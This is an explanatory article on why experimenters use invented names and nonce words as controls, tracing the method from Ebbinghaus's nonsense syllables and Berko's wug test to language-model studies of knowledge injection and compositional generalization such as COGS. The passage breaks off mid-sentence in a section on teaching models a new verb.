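# Invented entities and nonce words as controls in language model experiments

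## Why put invented names and words into an experiment on a language model?

Researchers who test language models often use nonce words or invented entities in their materials. Nonce words are words that an experimenter makes up and that have no established meaning; "wug" is the best-known example. Invented entities are people, places, products or organizations with no counterpart in the world or in published fiction. Language models have usually been trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone experiments on them, and using invented names and words helps researchers separate the effect of the experiment from the effect of that text.

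A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. It processes text as tokens, which come from a fixed list and are often pieces of words. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 65,536 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, whereas "Cultramive", a bicycle company invented for the study, is almost certainly split into several.

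Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that it predicts each next token better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fine-tuning that continues next-token prediction on plain documents from fine-tuning on instructions. Prompting doesn't change the weights, because the experimenter only adds information to the text that the model processes before it answers. The pretraining prior is whatever the model already expects about a word, name or fact because of its pretraining text.

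That prior makes it hard to tell where an answer came from. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on an article about Marie Curie, ask for her birthplace and get "Warsaw". The answer may have come from the article or from any of thousands of older pages. Researchers can rarely look up how often the fact appeared in the pretraining text. Developers seldom release that text, and even when they do, it is so large that the model's exposure to any one fact is nearly impossible to estimate, as *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out. Searching the text for a particular phrase misses every sentence that words the same fact differently, which *LMEnt* (2025) gives as a reason for building a training corpus with every entity labelled.

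This confusion has already made well-known tests less reliable. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set designed so that no model could answer the questions without the accompanying documents. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% without them, measured by word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. A system that looks up documents and scores well on MuSiQue may therefore owe part of its score to memory.

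### A small example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers write a short article about each of 100 real and 100 invented scientists, and every article gives a birthplace. They ask a model for all 200 birthplaces, fine-tune it on the articles, and ask again.

| | Right before | Right after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scientists | 55 | 90 | 35 |
| Invented scientists | 0 | 60 | 60 |

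The model learned more from the articles about invented scientists, which added 60 right answers, than from those about real scientists, which added 35. The scores after training alone would suggest the opposite, because the model could already give 55 of the real scientists' birthplaces before training.

Only 45 of the real scientists' birthplaces were left to learn, and the model learned 35 of them, or 78%, compared with 60% of the invented scientists' birthplaces. Perhaps facts about real people are easier to learn. Or perhaps pretraining had left traces of many of those 45 facts, too weak to produce an answer but strong enough to make the facts easier to learn in fine-tuning. The second possibility is a serious one because Davidson and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, found that the models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. A model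 that scores zero on an open question can therefore still have a good deal of knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses such hidden knowledge to predict which facts a model will learn from fine-tuning.

With the invented scientists there is no trace to worry about, so the gain of 60 comes from the fine-tuning, though some of it may still be guesswork. If many of the articles give Vienna as the birthplace, a model can score a few points by answering "Vienna" every time. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) guards against this by training a model on 50 of 100 made-up facts and keeping the other 50 as untaught controls. Sixteen answers occurred in both halves, so if the model was just repeating popular answers, the control score could show it.

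The same subtraction works for prompts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a model's forecast on a question with its forecast on the same question plus a dated news item, which largely cancels whatever the model already had from pretraining. It can also work on a finer scale than right and wrong. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a model on a single training example and measured how the loss on other sentences changed:

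influence on sentence *p* = loss on *p* after training − loss on *p* before training

The loss measures how improbable a sentence is under the model, so a negative result means training made the sentence more likely. A full analysis must also account for differences between names, which a single subtraction ignores.

### Kinds of stimulus

Made-up materials differ in what they take away from the model. A nonce word takes away word meaning. Matelsky and colleagues joined random syllables into pronounceable words and trained on sentences such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". The model has no earlier use of "klarbu" to draw on, though the sentence's grammar still marks it as a noun and as a kind of pimjon. *LECAT* (2026) also controlled the rest of the training text, by training a small model from scratch on simple stories mixed with statements that linked "valins" with being poor and "pezzdens" with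 being fast.

A model can't have learned facts about an invented entity before the experiment, but it can have learned about that type of entity. Davidson and colleagues taught models that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. No earlier text connects the two, but pretraining text contains plenty about what diseases and cures are, and the model can use all of it.

Planted facts are statements about invented or real things that experimenters put into training text or a prompt to measure their effect. They let experimenters know how often a model has seen a fact, at least when the pretraining text doesn't already state it. Gaber and colleagues planted 2,048 facts about invented entities and set the dose for each group at 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each of two languages. In their validation runs, models trained without the facts (a dose of zero) scored about chance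 on multiple-choice questions. These scores serve as the "before" column of the table above.

A renamed world is a copy of a real body of facts in which the experimenter consistently replaces every name with an invented one. In Gu and colleagues' version, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale. The relations between the entities stay the same, but the model can't use what it learned about the real names. The knowledge advantage gap is the model's score with the real names minus its score with the invented ones.

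False statements about real entities conflict with the model's prior instead of avoiding it. If a model starts to give the false answer, it probably didn't learn that answer in pretraining. But the strength of the prior varies from one statement to the next. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, sorted roughly ten thousand false facts into four classes: egregious ones that contradict strong world knowledge, subtle ones that are plausible, ones about events before the model's training cutoff (the date at which its training text ends), and ones about events after it. They fine-tuned a single model to accept any claim in a marked part of the prompt. On questions about a claim's consequences, this model relied on claims from the first three classes nearly as often as models that had each trained on thousands of documents about one claim. It did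 worse on claims about events after the cutoff, where it had no prior to overcome. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no background on those events and so attributed the claim to the prompt. The absence of a prior therefore has its own effects, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a weaker version of a contrary prior.

Characters from published fiction belong in none of these classes. Sherlock Holmes does not exist, but a model's training text includes many mentions of his address, his friend and his cases, and of Arthur Conan Doyle having made him up. The model therefore has a strong prior about him from pretraining. For this reason, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) separates real entities such as penicillin, fictional ones such as Cyberdyne Systems from the *Terminator* films, and made-up ones such as Orrenhaus Labs. In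 its experiments, models completed a sentence stating whether each entity was real or fictional. Before any further training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, which reflects correct knowledge it had already learned.

The fictional and made-up entities had different baseline scores. In the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, real entities scored 86.5 percentage points above the fictional ones and 78.0 above the made-up ones, so unknown names scored as 8.5 points more real, on average, than famous fictional ones. Qwen3-14B showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. An experimenter who pools Hogwarts with Orrenhaus Labs combines an entity that appears in a great deal of the model's training text with one that appears in none of it.

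### The alternatives to invention

Real material that the model has never met would avoid the artificiality of made-up names, and researchers have looked for it in several places.

Events after the training cutoff are the most popular choice. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 126 facts about events of 2024, including the Olympic Games, the US presidential election and the EU AI Act. Before fine-tuning, most of the models already answered 5 to 10% of the questions correctly, and larger ones about 15%. Training on questions and answers raised the average to 48%, so the head start was modest. It was also unsurprising, since the AI Act, for one, had been under public debate since 2021. News is partly predictable from older news. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), five of six models did better on questions about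 later events after extra training on text from before those events. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The cutoff is also hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point where the quality of the answers dropped. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its answers stayed good until late 2024. A researcher who relied on the stated cutoff would have treated a year of familiar events as new. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge between them. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes part of the problem to imperfect removal of duplicates and to web collections that contain text from periods other than their dates suggest.

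Recent events also stop being unfamiliar once the next generation of models trains on them. For a 2025 paper that used news from 2023 and 2024, Abonizio and colleagues chose Llama-2, whose training text ended in September 2022.

Very obscure real items do not expire in this way, but obscurity depends on the model. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, drew 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter throws away. Qwen3.5-2B failed completely on 81% of them, while the three strongest models failed on 2 to 3%. Some of that success is because an obscure page can be about a famous person. One question, for example, is about Mother Teresa's date of birth. Even so, material that looks rare is not reliably new to a large model.

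Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found mostly unfamiliar links in biomedical and academic databases. Their base models answered only 3.8 to 6.0% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, and when they analyzed a model's internal workings, they removed the items it could already answer. The facts were therefore fairly new to the models, although many of the drugs and proteins in them had probably appeared in the pretraining data in other contexts.

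Obscure items also differ from famous ones in ways other than fame. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) groups rare entities, specialist fields and languages with little written material under the same heading, so a comparison of well-known with little-known items can easily become a comparison of different subjects, such as history and biochemistry. Researchers cannot rank real items by familiarity with much confidence either. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, which uses medical and genetic terms from common to very rare, has to estimate the model's exposure to each term from two outside sources.

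Private data, such as a firm's internal memos, has presumably never appeared on the public web. But the people and products in the memos may well have, and so may press releases that repeat half the contents. The owner can seldom publish the material, so outsiders cannot check whether any of it was already public or repeat the experiment.

### Three assumptions

Invented names and words avoid these difficulties but rely on other assumptions, including that the model has not seen them in training. Matelsky and colleagues ignored token statistics when they built their words, because favouring common fragments would have raised the chance of producing a word from the training text. But they only spot-checked the results, and a random string of syllables can be a real surname.

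An invented word can also bring expectations of its own. "Tavoxidine", a made-up name that Nutter and colleagues used, sounds like a drug before any sentence describes it as one. Matelsky and colleagues found "massive variance" in their measurements from irrelevant features such as which new words were used, even though all the words came from the same generator. They averaged over ten random draws to reduce it.

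The last assumption is that the invented item differs from the real one only in familiarity. Gu and colleagues support this by matching types, so that a university gets a university's name, not a bank's. Tokens are harder to match. Earlier work had suggested that models transfer knowledge differently for frequent and rare tokens, so Gaber and colleagues repeated their main experiments with invented people who had common human names. This keeps the tokens ordinary but makes the names less novel, because the training text contains many real people with the same names.

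## What did psychologists and linguists learn from nonsense words?

Psychologists had to control for prior knowledge long before language models existed. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus set out to measure how much repetition it takes to learn something by heart. He made up syllables to avoid the associations that poetry and prose carry. A reader finds one line beautiful and the next funny, and remembers them for reasons that have little to do with repetition.

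Each syllable had a vowel sound between two consonants. Ebbinghaus used 19 opening sounds, 11 vowels and diphthongs, and 11 closing sounds, which gives 19 × 11 × 11 = 2,299 syllables. He shuffled them, drew series of different lengths at random, and read each series aloud at 150 beats a minute, keeping time by a ticking watch. He repeated each series until he could recite it without hesitating, and measured the work by how long this took. He tested himself this way for more than a year in 1879–80 and again in 1883–84. The encyclopedia entry *Ebbinghaus, Hermann* quotes the psychologist Edward Titchener, who considered nonsense syllables the biggest advance in the study of association since Aristotle.

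Ebbinghaus's nonsense syllables were not entirely unfamiliar to him. His method for forming them produces some ordinary German words, such as *Haus* (house) and *Tisch* (table), although he reported that only a few dozen of many thousands of combinations had a meaning. He also reused the syllables after going through the whole set, so only their order was new after the first round.

Ebbinghaus was puzzled that some series of nonsense syllables were much harder to learn than others, for no reason he could find. The difficulty varied about as much as it did when he memorized cantos of Byron's *Don Juan*. He suspected that his mother tongue had made some combinations of letters and syllables easier for him than others.

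Psychologists later found a way to measure this unevenness. Glaze asked students whether each of a set of nonsense syllables meant anything to them, and the proportion who said yes became the syllable's association value. An English speaker may well think of "river" on seeing RIV but of nothing on seeing XUQ. Association value predicts how easily people learn and remember a syllable. It also agrees with a statistical measure of how predictable the syllable's letters are from one another. Real words are even easier to learn. Hinck, in *The Effect of Association Value of Nonsense Syllables*, cites work by Guilford in which people needed about a third as many trials to learn three-letter words as to learn the same number of nonsense syllables.

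### Berko's wug test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko used made-up words to test whether young children know rules for English word endings or have only memorized the forms they hear. A child who says "witches" may be repeating a word she has heard, but a child who learns the made-up word "gutch" and then says "gutches" can't be, because she has heard only the singular.

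Berko gave the full test to 80 children. Of these, 19 were preschoolers aged four and five, and 61 were first-graders aged between five and a half and seven. She also tested 12 adults, all college graduates, and used their answers to mark the children's. The test used 27 coloured cards. One showed a birdlike animal, which Berko called a wug, and then two of them. She read out "There are two ____", and the child supplied the missing word. A card for the past tense showed a man with a steaming pitcher on his head who "knows how to spow". Berko said that he did the same thing yesterday, and the child completed "Yesterday he ____".

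The regular English plural has three pronunciations. It is an *s* sound after consonants such as *p* and *t* ("hops"), a *z* sound after most other sounds ("bids"), and an extra syllable after hissing or buzzing sounds such as *s*, *z* and *ch* ("glasses"). The regular past tense also has three, with *t* in "stopped", *d* in "climbed" and an extra syllable in "melted". Berko chose her nonsense words to cover these cases.

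| Ending required | Made-up words (% of children correct) | Real word (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, *s* or *z* sound | wug 91, lun 86, tor 85, heaf 82, kra 79 | |
| Plural, extra syllable | tass 36, gutch 36, kazh 31, niz 28 | glass 91 |
| Past, *t* or *d* sound | bing 78, gling 77, rick 73, spow 52 | |
| Past, extra syllable | mot 33, bod 31 | melt 73 |

Berko modelled the nonsense word "tass" on "glass". Nine children in ten could say "glasses", but more than half of those children could not say "tasses". If she had tested only the real word, she would have concluded that all of them had mastered this plural. Their usual mistake was to leave the word unchanged, and they confidently said "one tass, two tass".

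A child can form a correct plural without choosing between the *s* and *z* sounds. English speakers cannot comfortably pronounce *z* straight after *k*, so a child who adds some kind of *s* to "bik", another of Berko's words, will get "biks" right. English allows both sounds after *n*, *r* or a vowel, as in "hens" and "hence", so Berko included "lun", "tor" and "kra" to test the choice. No child chose the *s* sound for these words, and those who answered wrongly repeated the singular.

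Berko also compared endings that sound nearly identical but have different grammatical functions. Only 28% of the children could form the plural "nizzes", but 49% could form the possessive "niz's" and 48% could form the verb "nazzes", as in "he nazzes every day". Pronunciation therefore can't explain the difference. Berko suggested that children might have heard more possessives than plurals of this kind.

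### Rule or analogy?

Berko concluded that the children had rules, and she still said so decades later in an interview quoted in The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don't Know About Plurals*. Her test excludes the possibility that the child was recalling "wugs" from memory, but it is less clear that it excludes analogy. A child who knows "bug" and "bugs" could form "wugs" by copying that pattern, without any general rule.

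Similar-sounding irregular verbs strongly influenced the adults' answers. Half of the adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of "bing", and 75% gave "glang" or "glung" for "gling". Berko counted only about ten English verbs in *-ing* that form their past this way, but they are common and sound alike. Only one of the 86 children who saw these cards said "bang".

The children's errors count against the simplest kind of analogy. If they had copied the most similar word they knew, "glasses" should have led them to "tasses". But more sophisticated kinds of analogy remain possible. *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2021) reviews computer models that inflect a new word by comparing it with the most similar stored words, without hand-written rules. A wug test can therefore show that someone goes beyond memorized forms without showing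 how they do it.

The wug test also works best in a language whose speakers agree on the answer. All the adults Berko tested said "wugs", which gave her a standard for marking other answers. German nouns take one of several plural endings or none, and some also change their vowel. No one can fully predict a noun's plural from its sound, gender or meaning. In the German wug studies that Heitmeier and colleagues describe, native speakers gave widely varying plurals for the same made-up noun. A researcher who marked one of those plurals as correct would be measuring agreement with that choice as much as knowledge of German.

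### Two ways to separate grammar from meaning

A wug card puts one unknown word into an otherwise ordinary English sentence. Lewis Carroll used several at once in "Jabberwocky", a poem from *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), where "the slithy toves / Did gyre and gimble in the wabe". A reader can tell that the toves are things, that there are several of them, that "slithy" describes them and that "gyre" and "gimble" are things they did. The clues are the word order, the word endings and the small grammatical words ("the", "did", "and", "in"), which Carroll kept from ordinary English.

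Researchers who study language in the brain use "Jabberwocky sentences", which have normal grammar but made-up content words. In 2001, Hahne and Jescheniak recorded people's electrical brain responses to ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences in sessions at least a week apart. Phrase structure errors produced the same early response with both kinds of sentence. So at least some of the brain's grammatical processing doesn't depend on knowing what the content words mean.

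In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky used real words instead of invented ones to make a meaningless sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers still recognize it as grammatical, but they reject the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky argued that either string was unlikely to have occurred in English before, so speakers could not be telling them apart by having heard one of them. Berko made the same kind of argument about a single word, "gutches".

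Chomsky's reader already knows that "ideas" is a noun and "sleep" can be a verb, and has other associations with those words. Carroll's reader has to work out the word classes from the sentence, though his invented words can also suggest meanings. Later in the book, Humpty Dumpty explains to Alice that "slithy" means "lithe and slimy", and many readers will have sensed something similar before they reach the explanation.

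### How to build a pseudoword

Experiments on word recognition probably use the most made-up words. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and press one button if it is a word and another if it isn't. The researcher measures how quickly and accurately they respond, for example to common and to rare words. If all the made-up strings looked like "xqfz", people could reject them at a glance and would hardly have to recognize the real words, so the made-up strings need to look like real words in every respect.

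Whether a string could be a word depends partly on phonotactics, the patterns that govern which sounds can follow one another in a language. English allows "blick" but not "bnick", although neither is a word. *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords* reserves "pseudoword" for forms that are possible but have no meaning, and "nonword" for impossible ones. People also distinguish among pseudowords, finding some entirely typical of their language and others barely acceptable. Vitevitch, Luce and colleagues (1997) cite a 1967 experiment by Messer in which even three-year-olds judged nonsense words with permissible sound sequences to be more like English words than those with illegal or very rare ones.

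A pseudoword's similarity to particular real words also matters. A lexical neighbour of a string is usually defined as a real word that differs from it in one letter. For example, "clant" has "plant", "slant" and "chant" as neighbours. Pseudowords that resemble real words more closely are easier to remember, so two legal pseudowords can produce quite different results in an experiment.

Researchers used to take pseudowords from lists that combined legal syllable parts, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added syllable. Keuleers and Brysbaert (2010), in *Wuggy*, presented a program that builds pseudowords to match a given real word and doesn't need a complete list to search through. With "plant" as the model word, it works roughly like this:

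1. The program starts from a dictionary of the language in which every word is already divided into syllables. It splits each syllable into an onset (the opening consonants), a nucleus (the vowel) and a coda (the closing consonants). "Plant" becomes *pl* + *a* + *nt*.
2. It counts how often each part follows each other part in the dictionary. These are the transition frequencies. Many English words have *a* after *pl*, and none begins with *tl*, so a candidate such as "tlant" can never arise.
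3. It chains parts together along transitions that do occur, and keeps candidates with the same structure as the model word. The user can require that a candidate share a fixed proportion of its parts with the model, often two thirds. "Clant" and "plask" each change one part of three.
4. It compares the transition frequencies of each candidate with those of "plant" and prefers the closest matches, so that the made-up word is built from about equally common sequences.
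5. It checks the results against the dictionary and discards real words. It can also report how many neighbours each candidate has, which lets the researcher match on that too.

Wuggy can make pseudowords in languages including Basque, Dutch, English, French, German, Serbian, Spanish and Vietnamese. It matches them to real words only in form, so they can still remind people of something. Requiring them to look like real words makes this more likely.

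### What made-up words still suggest

Some researchers deliberately make nonce words that resemble real ones. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave people and language models a wug test with items such as "mucumber", "rospital" and "forpedo", made by changing the first consonant of existing words. These items are pronounceable, but anyone who thinks of "hospital" on reading "rospital" can form the plural by copying "hospitals". This weakens the argument that a correct answer must come from a rule.

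Removing close neighbours doesn't remove all associations. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, generated nonce words with Wuggy and threw out any that were one letter away from a dictionary word, shared a stem with one or sounded the same as one. They then showed 281 students seven words at a time and asked which three had most to do with, for example, hearing. A computer program had already rated the words on the same question and given three of the seven high ratings, including "crilollering" for hearing.

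Gupta and colleagues found a significant correlation between the students' choices and the ratings for 6 of the 11 senses and body parts they tested. There should have been no correlation if the words had suggested nothing. It was strongest for sensations from inside the body, including emotions (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), and for hearing (0.69). For the other five, including touch and smell, they found no reliable correlation. The students had to pick three words whether or not any seemed to fit. The researchers had also chosen words with extreme ratings, so typical nonce words may well suggest less than these did.

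Part of the effect probably comes from familiar word endings. One of the words for internal sensations, "caeduseousness", ends like "nervousness" and "consciousness". The letters "tion" also made students more likely to choose a word for internal sensations. Smaller fragments can carry meaning in a similar way. The *gl-* in "glitter", "gleam" and "glow" is a phonestheme, a group of sounds that recurs in words with related meanings but is not a grammatical unit such as a prefix.

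People also link sounds to meanings when no particular word seems to be involved, which linguists call sound symbolism. In 1929 Edward Sapir told people that "mal" and "mil" both meant "table" and asked which table was larger; most chose "mal". Newman (1933) continued this work with pairs of made-up words in which one was to mean something large and the other something small. Whether the supposed meanings were objects, activities or qualities had no apparent effect on the choices. A 2018 meta-analysis by Fort, Lammertink and colleagues, with data from 425 children aged 4 to 38 months, also found a moderate tendency to match round-sounding words such as "bouba" to round shapes.

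Berko also came across a link between vowels and size by accident. When she asked what one would call a very tiny wug, half of the adults said "wuglet". Two of the children said "wig", using a narrower vowel for the smaller animal.

Sound symbolism can affect what people learn, too. In one set of experiments, participants rated 100 made-up words for size and wrote definitions for them as if the words were product names. Words with sounds like *b* or *k* and back vowels such as *oo* seemed larger than words with sounds like *f* or *s* and front vowels such as *ee*. Other participants then studied words paired with definitions and recalled a definition better when it fitted the size the word suggested. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when the experimenters paired each definition with a different word that suggested a fitting size.

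People have no stored answer for a nonce word, but they may still have associations with it. An impression that a wug is large or small doesn't help anyone form its plural, so Berko could safely ignore it, but it could distort an experiment on how well people learn that a wug is large. Researchers usually guard against this by using many made-up words and swapping them between meanings, so that the word for the large object in one group of participants is the word for the small one in another. Even then, the words are only a sample of those the researcher might have invented. In 1973, Herbert Clark named the error of treating such a sample as the whole population the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

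## What do nonce words reveal about a model's grammar and word learning?

Berko's test works because no child has ever heard the word "gutch". Early tests of grammar in neural networks could use ordinary English words for the same purpose, because the networks started from random weights. Researchers could make a word new to the network in some grammatical position by keeping it out of that position in the training sentences. This doesn't work for pretrained models, whose pretraining data may already contain the word in that position, but researchers kept running the old tests on them for a couple of years.

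### How pretraining broke a grammar test

In *COGS* (2020), Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen presented a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "Emma liked the hedgehog", for example, should identify Emma as the one who likes and the hedgehog as the one she likes. Kim and Linzen restricted how the training sentences use certain words. "Hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as part of the subject ("The hedgehog saw the cat"), while the test sentences use it as an object, as in the sentence about Emma. A model can translate the test sentences correctly by combining what it has learned about the word "hedgehog" with what it has learned about grammatical objects, an ability linguists call compositional generalization.

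One sentence gives a model very little evidence about a word. When Kim and Linzen gave their three models 100 sentences for each restricted word instead of one, all three did significantly better.

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) then fine-tuned T5, which had been pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text. It got about 83% of the test sentences right, compared with 44% for the same network without pretraining. Pretraining seemed to teach models to recombine words.

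Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, gave a less flattering explanation of T5's scores. C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, almost certainly contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so the combination was probably not new to T5 even though the fine-tuning data left it out. They compared this to running Berko's test with the real word "slug" instead of "wug". Their paper was the foundational demonstration of this problem in language models. T5's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument applies to every pretrained model since.

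According to Kim and colleagues, the test is whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X" without having come across it. Seeing the word in the second position is therefore already a hint, even though C4 contains no logical formulas and so never showed T5 the answers.

Some of Orhan's own results are harder to explain this way. Models pretrained on non-English text, or even on program code, also did significantly better on COGS than models trained from scratch. These models had presumably seen English test words such as "hedgehog" very rarely, so part of the benefit must come from something more general than exposure to those words.

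Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words in two ways to find out how much exposure mattered. First, they used strings of letters such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw". They made four sets by combining two lengths (short or long) with two patterns (random letters or alternating consonants and vowels), and searched C4 to check that it contained none of them. T5 processes such a string as a series of familiar tokens.

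The second was to add a new token to T5's vocabulary for each of the 21 words. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. The new tokens' embeddings played no part in pretraining, so Kim and colleagues could be sure, without searching any text, that T5 had never seen the tokens. They tried starting the embeddings from random values, from the average of the existing embeddings plus some noise, and from leftover embeddings that T5 had never used.

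The table shows T5's accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Form of the restricted words | All test sentences | Restricted word in a new use | Restricted word in the use seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Strings of letters (four sets) | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New embeddings, random start | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New embeddings, average start | 6 | 7 | 38 |
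| New embeddings, leftover | 6 | 7 | 40 |

The first column is lower than the second because it includes sentences with unfamiliar structures, such as deeper nesting. T5 gets only 5% of those right even with ordinary words.

With the strings, accuracy on all test sentences fell by 14 to 19 percentage points. Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalize by about that much. But the last two columns of their results show that T5 did no worse with a string in a new use than in the use it had been trained on. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the strings being unfamiliar, and little of it from their being in a new position.

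### Is a new embedding a fair test?

New embeddings caused a much larger drop, and this time the new position mattered. With randomly initialized embeddings, T5 was right 79% of the time when a new token appeared in its familiar use and 37% of the time when it appeared in a new one. T5 could produce the new tokens, since it reproduced its training examples perfectly and about 97% of its answers for words in new uses contained at least one new token, as they should. But the formulas in those answers were often wrong.

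Kim and colleagues argue that a strictly rule-based system would not have this problem, because a rule about objects applies to any noun, whatever numbers represent it. They also tested a smaller version of T5 with no pretraining, which scored 75% with new embeddings, while the pretrained version scored 28%. So the network can do the task with this kind of input, and pretraining made it worse at the task.

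Still, a random embedding may be an unfair input for a pretrained model in particular. During pretraining, the rest of the network adapts to embeddings that change along with it, so a random list of numbers may resemble nothing it has processed before. People never encounter a nonce word in this form either, since they hear or read it as a sequence of familiar sounds or letters. Kim and colleagues consider their short, pronounceable strings the closest match to experiments on people, and say it is unclear what a new embedding would correspond to in a human learner.

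Unfamiliar numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average of the existing embeddings should be a fairly ordinary starting point, and it gave worse results than random values. The average may have caused a problem of its own, since all 21 words started out nearly identical. Accuracy went up and down as pretraining increased, from 75% with none to 52% at 50 million tokens, 79% at 100 million, 72% at a billion and 28% at a trillion. The trillion-token model also differed in its training data, which was C4, while the other pretrained models were trained on Wikipedia.

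The safest conclusion is that T5's grammar depends on how a word is represented, whereas strict rules would apply regardless. T5 could still use new words reasonably well when they were made of letters. The result with new embeddings matters most in practice to developers who add tokens to a finished model.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with strings on COGS and extended it to two other benchmarks. In GeoQuery, the model turns human-written questions about geography into database queries. In SCAN, it turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The made-up words sharply reduced the accuracy of T5 and BART, another pretrained model, but not that of models trained from scratch.

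Changing the words also affected which models looked best, so a researcher could choose a different model depending on the nouns and verbs in the test. Sun and colleagues ranked six models on each version of each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement between rankings on the original benchmark and on the versions with made-up words was about 0.6 for COGS and below 0.3 for SCAN. By comparison, repeating an unchanged test with different random seeds gave 0.76 on average.

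### Replacing every content word

Models trained from scratch were unaffected, which isn't surprising because "hedgehog" is as new to them as "bahufowu". *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) applied the same idea to an entire training corpus. Parra trained some small models on short stories in simple English, and others on the same stories with a pseudoword in place of every content word. Each word always had the same replacement, so the relabelled stories kept the original grammar, word frequencies and patterns of which words appear together. They lost only the familiar word forms.

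Parra measured how well a model's internal activity predicts brain scans of people reading English sentences. The average correlation was 0.107 for models trained on the ordinary stories and 0.115 for those trained on the relabelled ones, with three training runs of each. The difference was not statistically significant. Familiar word forms don't seem necessary for a model to resemble the brain in this respect.

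Parra points out that similar scores do not prove the two kinds of model equivalent. In the same set of experiments, shuffling the words within each sentence of the training stories had no detectable effect on the score, and neither did randomly swapping content words for others of the same part of speech. Since a model trained on scrambled English does about as well as one trained on English, the measure is probably too insensitive to detect much of what relabelling might have changed.

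### Learning a new word from a few sentences

The COGS experiments taught each new word with one sentence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, asked how many sentences a model needs and how closely they must resemble the test. They trained small models from scratch on 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and added sentences with made-up words, each repeated up to 100 times.

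One of their seven tests concerns gender. The model should find "wug has devoted herself" more probable than "wug has devoted himself" if the training text has treated this wug as female. The extra training sentences came in three kinds:

- the test sentence itself, "wug has devoted herself"
- a sentence with the same structure and other words, such as "wug is painting herself"
- a sentence with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work"

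The models learned from the test sentence itself, though faster for some points of grammar than for others. For some points of grammar, they failed to learn from sentences with the same structure but different words, even after many repetitions. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped. A model that prefers "wug has devoted herself" after reading exactly that may therefore have learned about the sentence without learning anything about the word "wug". Oba and colleagues note that their models and training text were small, so a larger model might do better.

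The experiments used numbered tags as made-up words and gave each tag its own token. A pronounceable word like "wug" could be split into pieces of real words, which tend to occur in particular positions, and a model could infer grammar from them. Because these models were trained from scratch, the tags did not have the disadvantage that new embeddings have in a pretrained T5.

Other researchers use models' learning of nonce words to decide what to test on children. English speakers can say both "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna" and "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat", but not every verb allows both patterns, and children have to learn which do. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) trained models on speech addressed to children and then taught them a new verb, "pilk", from a single sentence such as "She pilked the ball to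 mommy". They then measured the probability the models assigned to the verb in the other pattern.

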